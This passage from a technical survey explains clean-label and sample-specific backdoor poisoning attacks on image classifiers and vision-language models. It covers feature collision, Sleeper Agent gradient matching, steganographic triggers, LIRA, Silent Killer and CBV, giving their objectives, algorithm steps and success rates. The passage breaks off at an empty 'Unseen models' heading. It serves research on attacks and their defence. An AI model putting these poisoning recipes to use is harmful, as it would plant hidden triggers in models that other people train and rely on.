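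They also tried a gentler way to make images hard to classify, using a generative network to blend each image a fifth of the way towards a picture from another class. This worked less well. Their explanation is that blending leaves the image blurry, so a model can learn to rely on the trigger only when the image has no strong features. That doesn't help at test time, when the trigger appears on a sharp picture of another class. An adversarial perturbation adds features of a wrong class, so the model has to learn to follow the trigger despite those features. An experiment with random noise supports this explanation. A little noise on the poisoned images typically helped the attack, but enough noise to wipe out the original features made it ineffective.

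Naturally hard images work without any perturbation, as expected if difficulty is what matters. Nguyen and colleagues ran the target-class images through a publicly available pretrained model and poisoned those whose features lay furthest from their neighbours. On CIFAR-10, with a plain BadNets patch on 5% of the target class, the success rate was 30.81% for randomly chosen images and 90.01% for the hard ones. For a trigger blended faintly over the whole image, the gain was smaller, from 28.94% to 47.68%. In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model first and picked images that it had learned and then forgotten, taking into account which wrong classes it had confused them with. With 1% of the samples poisoned, the patch's success rate rose from 37.24% to 82.13%.

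The random baselines in these two papers are much higher than those of Turner and colleagues, or the 2.60% that Zeng and colleagues found with 25 images. Part of the difference comes from the number of poisoned images. The patch and the training recipe probably explain some of the rest, since Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that poisoning results are highly sensitive to the test setup. The gains within each paper are more reliable than any comparison between papers.

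A better choice of trigger can also remove the need for per-image optimisation. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives a fixed trigger from a formula. Neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to have similar values, so the pattern that stands out most from natural variation is one that alternates at every pixel. The paper reports a success rate of up to 95.72% with a trigger budget of 10/255 and 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images.

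### Feature collision

The Label-Consistent attack puts the trigger in the poisoned images, where a careful inspector might spot it. Saha and colleagues wanted to keep it out of the training data. They worked on transfer learning, in which the victim downloads a pretrained network, freezes most of its layers and trains only the last one on their own images.

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the features that the frozen layers compute for an image. The attacker picks a patch $p$, an image $s$ from the source class and an image $x$ from the target class. He then looks for a poisoned image $\tilde{x}$ that solves

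$$\min_{\tilde{x}} \left\| \Phi(\tilde{x}) - \Phi(s \oplus p) \right\|_2^2 \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon ,$$

where $s \oplus p$ is the source image with the patch pasted on. To a person, $\tilde{x}$ looks like the target class, which is also its label. To the last layer, it looks like a patched source image.

It is easy to see why this works when the features are frozen. With two classes, the last layer computes a score $w \cdot \Phi(x) + b$ and predicts the target class when the score is positive. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the scores of the two images can differ by at most

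$$\left| w \cdot \Phi(\tilde{x}) - w \cdot \Phi(s \oplus p) \right| \;\le\; \|w\|_2 \, \left\| \Phi(\tilde{x}) - \Phi(s \oplus p) \right\|_2 .$$

Training pushes the score of $\tilde{x}$ above zero because its label is the target class. If the score exceeds the right-hand side, the patched source image must be on the same side of the boundary as $\tilde{x}$, although the victim never trained on the patched image.

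A poison fitted to one patched image may fool the model only on that same image, with the patch in the same place, as Saha and colleagues point out. Their algorithm therefore optimises a group of poisons against a changing sample:

1. Start with $K$ images of the target class.
2. Draw $K$ random source images and paste the patch on each at a random position.
3. Go through the poisons in turn and pair each with the nearest patched image, in feature space, that is still free.
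4. Take one gradient step that reduces the total distance within the pairs, and cut back any pixel change larger than the budget.
5. Return to step 2 with new source images, and stop when the loss is small.

The pairing lets the poisoned images spread across the region that patched source images occupy, much as cluster centres spread out in k-means clustering.

The main experiment used ten random pairs of ImageNet classes and the network AlexNet, with only its last layer retrained. The attacker added 100 poisons, each within 16/255 of its original, to 800 clean images of the target class. The patch covered less than 2% of the image. Accuracy on unseen source images with the patch was 98.7% for a clean model and 43.7% for the poisoned one, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 98.2%. With only two classes, every misclassified source image was assigned to the target class, so the attack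 success rate was 56.3%. On CIFAR-10, with 800 poisons and the patch always in the same corner, the success rate was 81.8%.

Saha and colleagues also ran BadNets in the same setting, with patched source images labelled as the target. With 100 poisons, accuracy on patched images fell to 42.4%, against 43.7% for the hidden version. With 400, the figures were 22.3% and 21.4% respectively. The hidden poisons were about as effective as mislabelled images, as expected if the last layer receives only features and the features nearly coincide. Perturbation size made little difference. Doubling the budget to 32/255 lowered accuracy on patched images only to 42.2%, and halving it raised accuracy to 46.0%. Patch size mattered far more, with accuracy at 63.0% for a patch 15 pixels wide and 11.8% for one 60 pixels wide.

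The argument about scores fails once the victim changes $\Phi$. In a version of the attack built on an earlier layer, accuracy on patched images was 50.4% when the victim retrained only the last layer and 64.6% when the victim retrained all three fully connected layers. When Souri and colleagues later tried feature collision on networks trained from scratch, its success rate stayed below 10%.

### Gradient matching

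A victim who trains from scratch has no fixed features to collide with, so Souri and colleagues wrote down directly what the attacker wants. He chooses perturbations $\delta_i$ for $M$ training images such that the model the victim ends up with misclassifies patched source images:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[ \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\theta(\delta)}(s \oplus p),\, t\right) \right] \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta(\delta) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\right).$$

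The expectation is over images of the source class. The problem is bilevel, with one optimisation inside another, because changing the perturbations changes the weights that training produces. Solving it exactly would require differentiating through the victim's entire training run.

Gradient matching, which Souri and colleagues took over from earlier work on poisoning, replaces the whole run with a single step. Let $g_{\text{adv}}$ be the average gradient, with respect to the weights, of the loss on patched source images labelled as the target class. This is the gradient that a dirty-label attack would feed into training. Let $g_{\text{poison}}$ be the average gradient on the $M$ perturbed images with their correct labels. If the victim takes a step of size $\eta$ on the poisons, the loss that the attacker cares about changes to

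$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \eta\, g_{\text{poison}}) \;\approx\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{adv}} \cdot g_{\text{poison}} .$$

The loss falls whenever the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so the attacker minimises

$$1 - \frac{g_{\text{poison}} \cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\|g_{\text{poison}}\| \, \|g_{\text{adv}}\|},$$

which is zero when the directions agree exactly. Each image gets its own perturbation within the budget, but the attacker has to optimise all of them together, because only their average gradient has to match.

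The approximation holds near the weights at which the attacker computed the gradients, but a victim's weights change considerably during training, partly under the influence of the poison. The attack, which Souri and colleagues named Sleeper Agent, therefore retrains its surrogate while optimising the perturbations. The standard version takes 250 optimisation steps. After steps 50, 100, 150 and 200, the attacker retrains the surrogate on the data as poisoned so far and continues with its new weights. The attacker poisons the target-class images with the largest gradients because, as in the earlier example of the well-classified bird, an image with a tiny gradient cannot contribute much to the average, whatever the gradient's direction.

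Both additions made a large difference on CIFAR-10:

| Version of Sleeper Agent | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Patch always in the same corner | 19.25% |
| Patch at random positions | 33.95% |
| Random positions and retraining | 59.42% |
| Random positions and choice of images | 63.49% |
| All three | 85.27% |

The result was 70.66% with two retrainings instead of four, and 86.48% with eight. Souri and colleagues also found that, during the victim's training, the poison gradients stayed much closer to the adversarial gradient when the attacker had used retraining and selection.

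The 2021 paper's main result is an attack success rate of 85.27% on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. The attacker perturbed 500 images, which is 1% of CIFAR-10 but 10% of the target class, within a budget of 16/255. Accuracy on clean images was 92.16%, compared with 92.31% for a clean model. The success rate fell to 24.71% with 50 poisoned images, and to 37.32% with 500 images and a budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, 500 poisoned images gave a success rate of 44%. The paper describes these images as 0.05% of the training set, but an ImageNet class has only about 1,300 images, so the attacker had altered more than a third of the target class. Results also varied greatly between pairs of classes, with the attack succeeding on almost every patched image for some pairs and very few for others.

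Gradient matching can work with an optimised trigger as well as an arbitrary patch. In *Silent Killer* (2023), adding gradient matching to an already optimised trigger raised attack success on MNIST from 78.72% to 97.03%.

### What has to carry over to unseen images

All three attacks use a fixed patch at test time, which the attacker chooses before computing any perturbation. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (2021) gives an example from Sleeper Agent in which the poisoned images are dogs with faint noise, and the trained model classifies patched horses as dogs. The attacker never adds the noise to a horse, so the success rates above measure how well the learned link between the patch and the class "dog" carries over to new horses. Saha and colleagues tested this link on images they had not used to make the poisons or train the classifier, placing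 the patch at ten random positions on each.

The perturbations can still be overfitted in other ways. Feature collision and gradient matching both fit the noise to a sample of patched source images, which has to represent those the attacker will encounter later. All three attacks also fit the noise to a surrogate model, and for Sleeper Agent this is the more serious problem. Poisons made on one ResNet-18 succeeded 85.27% of the time against a new network of the same architecture, but only 29.10% of the time against a MobileNetV2 and 31.96% against a VGG11. Making the poisons on several networks at once, none of them the victim's type, raised the average success rate to 53.60%. Turner and colleagues' attack was also weaker when they computed the perturbations on a different architecture and dataset, though it was still clearly better than a plain patch. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses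 in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists stronger assumptions about access to the victim's model among the typical drawbacks of clean-label and feature-collision attacks.

### One source class or many

The Label-Consistent perturbation does not involve a source class, and Turner and colleagues measured success on test images from all non-target classes. The other two attacks start from patched images of one class. In the Narcissus paper, Zeng and colleagues conclude that both "can only support one-to-one attacks", in which the trigger moves images from a single source class to the target. They argue that feature collision minimises the distance between one pair of classes. They grant that the bilevel problem behind Sleeper Agent looks general, but say that the algorithm aligns the gradients of one chosen pair of images.

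For feature collision, the results in the original paper contradict this. Saha and colleagues tested a version with many source classes on a classifier for 20 ImageNet categories, using 400 poisons. The patch made the classifier assign 30.7% of images from the other 19 categories to the target category, compared with 5% by chance. With a single source class, the rate was 69.3%, so the attack works from many classes, but less than half as well. Saha and colleagues attribute the drop to the variety of the source images, all of which a small set of poisons has to represent in feature space. A shared trigger faces much the same difficulty when it has to suit many images at once.

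The case of Sleeper Agent is less clear, because Souri and colleagues report no test with several source classes. When they drew the poisoned images from all classes, success fell to 41.90% at a poisoning rate of 1%, but the patched test images still came from one class. Zeng and colleagues' description of the algorithm is also not quite right. The algorithm compares the average gradient over all the poisons with the average gradient over many source images, and the formula allows the attacker to draw those source images from every class. It is unclear how well that would work, since gradients from different classes may partly cancel out.

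*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) describes a different kind of attack, in which the attacker changes only labels. With 500 poisoned labels on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 87.2% of the time when the source was the class "truck" and 58.1% when it was every class but the target. With 1,500 labels, the rates were 99.8% and 95.6%. Covering more source classes was mostly a matter of adding more poison, and the same may be true of gradient matching. Yang and colleagues describe the limitation more accurately when they write that researchers have mainly studied the two matching methods in source-specific settings.

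## Methods that generate a trigger for each image or combine both kinds

An attacker can train a network that takes an image and returns a perturbation for it, instead of using one fixed pattern or running a new optimisation for every image. Once the network is trained, each new image needs only a single pass through it.

In the notation used earlier, a function $g_\xi(x)$ with weights $\xi$ replaces the fixed perturbation $v$, and the attacker looks for

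$$\min_{\xi} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\theta(x_i + g_\xi(x_i)),\, t\right) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \|g_\xi(x)\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } x .$$

If $g_\xi$ returned the same output for every image, this would be the objective for a shared trigger. If it memorised a separate output for each $x_i$, it would match per-sample optimisation on those images, with no guarantee for any others. A trained network falls between these two cases. In the earlier two-pixel example, it could return $(1, 1)$ for image A and $(-1, 1)$ for image B, which recovers the full average gain of 3.5. Its output for image C would depend on whether the rule it learned from A and B also held for C.

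### A hidden message as the trigger

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, the attack with a trained encoder mentioned earlier, uses a method from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in images, instead of this objective. An encoder receives an image and a short string, such as the name of the target class or a random character, and returns an image that should look the same. A decoder has to recover the string from the returned image. The two networks train together on clean images, without a classifier, using one loss for mistakes in the recovered string and three that penalise visible differences between the original and returned images.

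The trigger is the difference between the encoder's output and its input. The attacker runs the encoder on some of the training images, always with the same string, and relabels them as the target class. These images share the hidden string, so a model trained on them learns to link it to the target class. At test time, the attacker runs the encoder on any image he wants the model to misclassify. He must be able to alter some of the training data, but he does not need to know anything about the victim's model or control its training.

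*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* reports a success rate of 99.5% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet with 10% of the training images poisoned. Clean accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 85.8% for an unpoisoned model. BadNets reached 99.7% success in the same setting. With 2% of the images poisoned, the sample-specific attack still had a success rate above 95%. These are dirty-label results, and 2% of this dataset is 2,000 images, so they are weak evidence of how the encoder would do in the clean-label setting. The poisoned images looked natural to people, but the perturbations would not fit within a budget of 16/255. The biggest change to a pixel value averaged 83 levels, and the reported signal-to-noise ratio corresponds to a typical change of about 11.

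The researchers also tested whether each trigger works only on its own image, by adding the trigger that the encoder had made for one test image to another. On ImageNet, the success rate fell from 99.5% to 23.3%, but on a face-recognition dataset of 100 people it fell only from 100% to 98.1%. They suggest this is because faces have similar features. They had also aligned and cropped the photographs, which makes them more alike. The face attack still meets the formal definition of a sample-specific attack, since every image receives a different trigger, but almost any of its triggers would have worked as a shared one.

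The encoder works well on datasets it was not trained on. An encoder trained on the face photographs gave a success rate of 99.4% when the attacker used it to poison ImageNet, and one trained on ImageNet gave 99.5% on the faces. The backdoored ImageNet model also assigned the target class to all 1,000 triggered images of random noise. These results suggest that the encoder has learned a general way of writing the string into any pixels it receives, rather than relying on details of particular photographs.

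### Training the generator and the classifier together

In the steganographic attack, the victim's model has to learn whatever signal the encoder happens to produce. Doan, Lao and colleagues, in *LIRA*, adapt the signal and the model to each other. Their generator adds noise $g_\xi(x)$ to an image, and they write the whole task as one problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha \, \mathcal{L}\left(F_\theta(x_i), y_i\right) + \beta \, \mathcal{L}\left(F_\theta(x_i + g_{\xi^*}(x_i)),\, t\right) \quad \text{where} \quad \xi^* = \arg\min_{\xi} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\theta(x_i + g_\xi(x_i)),\, t\right).$$

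The first term keeps the classifier accurate on clean images. The second trains it to assign triggered images to the target class. The condition on the right requires the generator to be the best one for the current classifier within the perturbation budget. This is again a bilevel problem, because the best generator depends on the classifier.

Doan and colleagues train the classifier and the generator in two stages. In the first, which lasts 50 passes through the data, the classifier trains against a frozen copy of the generator while a second copy keeps learning, and the second copy replaces the frozen one only after each pass. In the second stage, the generator stays fixed and only the classifier trains. This stage matters on harder datasets, where even a clean model can need several hundred passes to reach its best accuracy. They do not simply alternate one small update to the classifier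 with one to the generator, because they find this similar to training a generative adversarial network, in which two networks with opposing goals learn in turn, and it has similar problems. If the loss on triggered images drops to zero too quickly, the classifier can get stuck before it has learned the clean task.

The attack succeeded on 100% of triggered images on all four datasets tested, including CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and accuracy on clean images was about the same as an ordinary model's. The budget was 0.005, which is little more than one level out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A grid search over budgets from 0.001 to 0.1 showed no significant difference in performance.

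Results at such a small perturbation budget depend on what the attacker can control. Doan and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the victim's model, including its structure and weights, and supplies the trained model. The attacker can therefore keep training the classifier until it responds to noise that a normally trained model would ignore. Someone who only contributes training images cannot do this, so the 100% success rate in *LIRA* and the success rates of data-poisoning attacks measure quite different abilities.

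Doan and colleagues also tried a harder task, in which the trigger should make the model label each image as the next class in the list. On Tiny-ImageNet, the success rate was 59%, and the model's accuracy on clean images was 58%. These figures would be expected to be close, because a model has to recognise the original class before it can name the next one, and improving the trigger alone would not remove this limit.

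*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Anh Nguyen and Anh Tran, 2020) also gives each image its own trigger. According to *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, this attack is less of a threat in practice because it requires control of the training loss as well as the training images. Whether the trigger varies is separate from whether the attacker controls training. The steganographic encoder generates triggers that can work through poisoned data alone, but joint training gives the attacker much more freedom to make the trigger faint.

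### Moving images to where clean data is sparse

These attacks aim to succeed with little visible change to the image. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (May 2026) argues that visibility is the wrong focus if the backdoor has to survive later attempts to remove it. An image with an imperceptible trigger can have features much like those of many clean images, so a defender who retrains the model on clean images has plenty of examples in the region where the backdoor operates and can erase it. The paper concludes that the best sample-specific trigger moves each image into a region where clean data is sparse, and it trains a generator with an objective based on the ratio between two densities.

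The paper derives this result for a Bayes-optimal model of the victim's training, meaning one that learns the exact probability of each class at every point from the distribution of the training data. A simplified dirty-label case shows why the density of the data should matter. Let $p(x)$ be the density of clean images and $q(x)$ that of triggered ones, and let $\pi$ be the poisoning rate. If the clean images around $x$ belong to the target class with probability $a(x)$, then the probability that an ideal model gives the target class is

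$$P(t \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x) + (1-\pi)\, p(x)\, a(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1-\pi)\, p(x)} .$$

Suppose $\pi$ is 1% and no clean image near $x$ belongs to the target class, so $a(x) = 0$. Where the two densities are equal, the model gives the target class a probability of 1%. For the probability to exceed one half, triggered images must be more than 99 times as dense as clean ones. The attacker can reach that ratio most easily where $p(x)$ is tiny. Placing triggered images there also protects clean accuracy, because the model gives the wrong answer only where there are hardly any clean images.

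Under the formula, an attack can also succeed by making $a(x)$ large, which means moving the image into the region the target class already occupies. Narcissus does something close to this, since its trigger points towards the inside of the target class. The density argument and the Narcissus argument therefore favour moving a triggered image to different places. They are compatible because Zeng and colleagues designed Narcissus to plant a backdoor with very few poisoned images, whereas the method in the newer paper is mainly meant to make the backdoor survive removal.

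Much depends on how closely real training resembles the ideal, in which a model treats each point separately. A real network learns from a finite sample and extends what it has learned to nearby points, so its behaviour in a sparse region depends heavily on its architecture and on the clean images around that region. The argument about removal also assumes that the defender's corrections come from clean examples. Low density does not by itself require a different trigger for each image. BadNets uses a bright corner pixel as a shared trigger, and because that pixel is always dark in clean digits, every stamped image lies where there is no clean data. A generator can move each image into a sparse region in a different way, but the density condition alone does not show how much this helps.

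### Silent Killer

A generator normally produces both the training perturbations and the test triggers. An attacker can also design the two separately, optimising one shared trigger for test time and a perturbation for each poisoned training image to make that trigger easier to learn.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues combined shared and per-sample perturbations in a 2020 clean-label attack on video classifiers. *Silent Killer* describes their method as a version of Turner and colleagues' attack that uses a universal adversarial perturbation, in the form of a small coloured patch, as the trigger. The patch is shared, while a separate perturbation for each poisoned example weakens its natural features, as in the original attack.

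*Silent Killer* (2023) combines a shared trigger with gradient matching. The attacker first trains a surrogate model on clean data and computes a universal perturbation that makes the surrogate classify images from one source class as the target class. This perturbation is the trigger. The attacker adds a copy of it to each target-class image chosen for poisoning. Gradient matching, as in Sleeper Agent, then adjusts the copies within the perturbation budget, so each poisoned image has its own perturbation. At test time, the attacker uses only the original trigger. The method assumes that the attacker can see the training set but does not control the victim's training.

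An earlier dirty-label attack used universal perturbations as triggers on CIFAR-10, with success rates of 96% to 100%. The researchers introduced the second step because results varied widely when they only added this kind of trigger to correctly labelled images of the target class. On MNIST, with 600 poisoned images (1% of the training set) and a budget of 64/255, the success rate was only about 25% for some of the 90 pairs of digits, which the researchers attribute to natural features that are easy to learn. Adding gradient matching raised the average success rate over all pairs by 18 percentage points.

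The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, with 500 poisoned images, a budget of 16/255 and 24 randomly chosen pairs of classes:

| Victim's model | Shared trigger only | Shared trigger and gradient matching |
|---|---|---|
| Small network on MNIST | 78.72% | 97.03% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 82.43% | 90.65% |
| MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 | 94.11% | 98.52% |
| VGG11 on CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 98.51% |

The average gain on CIFAR-10 was about 5 percentage points. Optimising the trigger made a much larger difference. In another ablation, the researchers kept gradient matching but replaced an ordinary coloured patch with an optimised one of the same size. Success rose from 57.42% to 95.92% on ResNet-18, from 25.25% to 97.35% on VGG11, and from 15.00% to 41.68% on MobileNetV2, an average gain of 46 points.

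The two gains come from different attacks. The first comparison used a faint perturbation over the whole image and the second used a visible patch, so together they don't show that the shared part accounts for nine tenths of the gain. The effect of each part may also depend on the other. If the trigger alone already succeeds 96% of the time, gradient matching can add at most four percentage points. It had much more room to help on the hardest pairs of digits, where the trigger often failed.

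Some of this success may come from the universal perturbation rather than the backdoor. When the researchers varied the number of poisoned images, they therefore included how often the trigger worked on unpoisoned models as a baseline. They noticed that their attack did well where the universal perturbation did well. They attributed the patch's weak result on MobileNetV2 to the difficulty of finding a good universal patch for that network.

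Optimising the trigger helps the attack transfer to a different architecture, which was Sleeper Agent's main weakness. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, and without retraining it during optimisation, *Silent Killer* succeeded 81.60% of the time on VGG11 and 90.92% on MobileNetV2, compared with about 30% for Sleeper Agent's poisons from a single surrogate. Transfer from MobileNetV2 to ResNet-18 was less reliable, with a success rate of 32.44%. The victims' clean accuracy was 82% to 86%, compared with 92% in Souri and colleagues' main experiment, so differences in training may account for part of the gap between the two attacks.

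### Erasing features with CLIP

*Silent Killer* needs a surrogate trained on data like the victim's, which is a strong requirement if the victim collects images from many sources and the attacker controls only one. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) replaces the surrogate with CLIP, a public OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a ship".

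The per-sample part removes the evidence of an image's class. Let $f(x)$ be the list of $C$ class scores that CLIP gives an image, scaled to add up to 1. For each image to be poisoned, the attacker solves

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} \left\| f(x_i + \delta) - \left(\tfrac{1}{C}, \dots, \tfrac{1}{C}\right) \right\|^2 ,$$

which makes the image look equally like every class to CLIP. Turner and colleagues push an image away from its own class, usually towards a wrong one, while this objective pushes it towards no class at all.

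The attacker adds a shared trigger on top of the erasing noise in training and uses the trigger alone at test time. Li and colleagues offer two versions of this trigger. The first is a targeted universal perturbation computed on CLIP. The second does not depend on the target class. It makes triggered images similar to one another in CLIP's feature space and different from their own clean versions, so that the trigger becomes the most prominent feature of each image. Neither version requires access to the victim's model or control of its training.

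The benefit of the erasing noise varies a lot. In a clean-label test on CIFAR-100, with VGG-16 as the victim, the noise multiplied the success rate by between two and just over three for all four triggers tested, including a plain patch. However, these gains started from a low base, and the paper describes the success rates in this setting as poor. The experiment also used a large number of poisoned images, 500, which is as many as CIFAR-100 has in an entire class. Doubling the noise budget to 16/255 improved success by more than 500% but made the changes easier to see.

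A test on aerial photographs gives a better idea of when the noise helps. The researchers poisoned 5% of a small training set in 21 categories and relabelled the poisoned images as farmland. In one version of the test, the attacker could poison images from all categories, and in the other only images from a single category. They also repeated the attack with a copy of CLIP that someone had tuned on satellite images. Each cell gives the success rate without the erasing noise and then with it:

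| Trigger and source of poisoned images | Ordinary CLIP | CLIP tuned on satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain patch, all categories | 91.6% → 92.1% | 91.6% → 95.2% |
| Plain patch, one category | 69.2% → 66.1% | 69.2% → 83.7% |
| Universal perturbation, all categories | 86.0% → 96.2% | 91.7% → 99.0% |
| Universal perturbation, one category | 72.2% → 71.9% | 82.3% → 86.5% |

When the attacker had only one category to work with, noise from the ordinary model did not help either of these triggers, but it raised the success of the class-independent trigger from 58.5% to 71.7%. Noise from the tuned model helped in every case, probably because a surrogate can only erase features it can detect, and ordinary CLIP was trained on relatively few photographs taken from above. The tuned model also produced better universal perturbations, so both parts of the attack depend on how well the surrogate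 represents the subject. In a few experiments on ordinary photographs, the noise slightly reduced the success of the universal triggers.

### CBV

*CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division of labour to vision-language models. The attacker wants a model that describes people as dogs when the trigger is present. The attacker can alter the images in the training data but not the captions, and publishes the poisoned dataset without any influence on how others train on it.

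The trigger is again a universal perturbation computed on CLIP, but it has no target class. The attacker maximises the mismatch between each image and its own caption, in effect averaged over many images. The resulting pattern pushes images away from their correct descriptions but not towards "dog", so the model can learn to link the trigger to that word only from the poisoned images.

Each poisoned image comes from a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. At every step it estimates the score, the direction in which the current image $x_t$ would become more probable. Guo and colleagues add two terms to this estimate:

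$$s'(x_t) = s(x_t) + \lambda_I \nabla_{x_t} S_I + \lambda_T \nabla_{x_t} S_T .$$

In CLIP's feature space, $S_I$ measures how similar the image being generated is to a picture that carries the trigger, and $S_T$ measures how similar it is to that picture's accompanying text. The weights $\lambda_I$ and $\lambda_T$ set how strongly each similarity guides generation. Generation starts from a partly noised copy of a clean image, so the result keeps much of the original's appearance while taking on features of the triggered picture. As in feature collision, the trigger itself never appears in the training image.

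Unlike all the earlier hybrids, *CBV* sets no limit on how much a pixel can change. Instead, the attacker changes only the most important region of the image, which he finds with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the areas that contributed most to a classifier's answer. He wants the poisoned image to look natural, even if it differs clearly from the original. On a standard index of structural similarity, where identical images score 1, the poisoned images scored 0.71 with this restriction and 0.55 without it.

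With 5% of the data poisoned, *CBV* made four vision-language models include the word "dog" in their output between 83% and 88% of the time, both when writing captions and when answering questions about images. Five older clean-label attacks, among them Narcissus, Hidden Trigger, Sleeper Agent and the video attack of Zhao and colleagues, succeeded at most 15% of the time. Guo and colleagues think that perturbations designed for classifiers carry too little meaning for a model that has to describe a whole scene. With 2% of the data poisoned, the success rate of *CBV* on LLaVA-1.5 was about 60%. Higher poisoning rates reduced the quality of the model's answers on clean images.

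Replacing the universal perturbation with a plain patch lowered success in captioning from 84.27% to 78.40%, and replacing it with noise lowered it to 74.16%. Removing the text term from the diffusion step lowered success from 85.77% to 74.47% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 83.83% to 72.09% on MiniGPT-v2. An optimised shared trigger is therefore useful to *CBV* but not essential, whereas in *Silent Killer* using an ordinary patch instead cut the attack's success by about half. The older attacks' low scores suggest that the way the poisoned images are made matters more in *CBV* than optimising the trigger, but those attacks differ from *CBV* in several respects, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the diffusion step.

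## How well triggers work on unseen images: the measurements

Almost every success rate quoted so far comes from test images that the attacker did not use when computing the trigger. But "unseen" covers several situations, some much harder than others. The new images may show the same classes as the images used to compute the trigger, or classes the attacker left out. They may also come from another dataset. If the trigger is a physical object in front of a camera, the attacker no longer controls the exact pixels. Working on an unseen model is a separate matter, although most experiments change the model and the images together.

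### New images of the same classes

How well a shared trigger works on new images depends heavily on how many images the attacker fitted it to. The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, for example, fooled GoogLeNet on just over 30% of new images when fitted to 500 images and at least three quarters when fitted to 10,000.

The linear picture used earlier gives a rough idea of how this growth should look, since the attacker has to estimate the signs of the average gradient from a sample of $N$ images. Suppose that the gradient at one pixel has mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ across images. The average over $N$ independent images then varies around $m$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so the chance of getting the sign right is about

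$$P_N = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,|m|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ here is the cumulative normal distribution. A wrong sign costs as much as a right one earns, so on average the pixel delivers a share $2P_N - 1$ of the gain it could give. If $|m|$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, this share is 38% with 25 images, 68% with 100 and 95% with 400. Further images add little at that pixel, though they still help at pixels where images agree less.

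The trigger for vision-language models described earlier behaved similarly, improving far more on new images than on those it was fitted to when the sample grew from 80 images to 400. The performance gap between the two is the most direct measure of overfitting. Narcissus has no such gap to measure, because every image used to optimise it already belongs to the target class.

### Classes that the optimisation left out

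Narcissus tests a harder kind of generalisation, because Zeng and colleagues count successes only on classes that the optimisation left out. Besides CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, they tested it on PubFig, a set of photographs of 83 public figures. They poisoned three of the 12,454 training images, all three showing the target person. The model then identified photographs of the other 82 people as the target 99.89% of the time when the trigger was added. At the same poisoning rate, a dirty-label patch never succeeded, and a dirty-label trigger blended over the whole image succeeded 30.17% of the time.

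They suggest that faces are less varied than the objects in the other datasets, which makes it easier to find a pattern that suits every class. The face photographs are also larger, which leaves more room for a pattern. The first explanation fits the earlier result that sample-specific triggers made for one face nearly always worked on another, while those made for one ImageNet photograph usually failed on another. A trigger therefore probably generalises more easily to a person left out of the optimisation than to a new kind of object.

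### Other datasets

A trigger may also have to work on a dataset with entirely different classes. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, say that a trigger made for CIFAR-10 cannot be used on CIFAR-100, though they give no figures. Most of their trigger is noise that pushes an image away from its correct class. They compute this noise on a network trained to recognise one dataset's classes, so it is not surprising that the noise has little use on a dataset without them.

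The steganographic encoder described earlier transferred between faces and ImageNet without this difficulty, because it can learn to hide a string in the pixels without knowing any classes. This suggests that transfer between datasets depends on how much the trigger relies on features of particular classes, and may depend less on whether the trigger is shared or made for each image.

Narcissus falls in between. It works even with a surrogate trained only on a different dataset, but the attacker optimises the trigger on CIFAR-10 birds, so only the general image features the surrogate has learned transfer between datasets. This is weaker evidence of transfer than a finished trigger working on a new dataset would be.

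### Physical scenes

A digital trigger reaches the model exactly as the attacker computed it, but a camera changes the trigger's colours, loses detail and may view it from any angle. Zeng and colleagues adapted Narcissus to these conditions by confining the trigger to a square of 8 by 8 pixels in images of 64 by 64. During optimisation, they placed the square at random positions, rotated it, shifted its hue and averaged the gradient over these changes. This technique, known as expectation over transformation, optimises the trigger to work on average across possible views, much as a shared trigger is optimised to work across different images, so it cannot depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

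They pasted the square onto 50 Tiny-ImageNet training images of bullfrogs and trained a ResNet-18 on the dataset. They then displayed the trigger on a phone screen in front of a camera. They kept it at its normal strength, since tripling the pixel values means little when the camera alters them anyway. For comparison, they trained two more models, one with a white square as the trigger and one with a square of random noise. Only the optimised square caused its model to predict "bullfrog".

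The evidence is a video and screenshots from it, with no count of successes and failures. It shows that a clean-label backdoor can respond to a physical trigger in at least some scenes, but not how often it does so or whether a printed trigger would work as well as a glowing screen. *BadNets* has a similar demonstration with a Post-it note on a stop sign, except that its trigger was arbitrary and its training labels were false.

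### Unseen models

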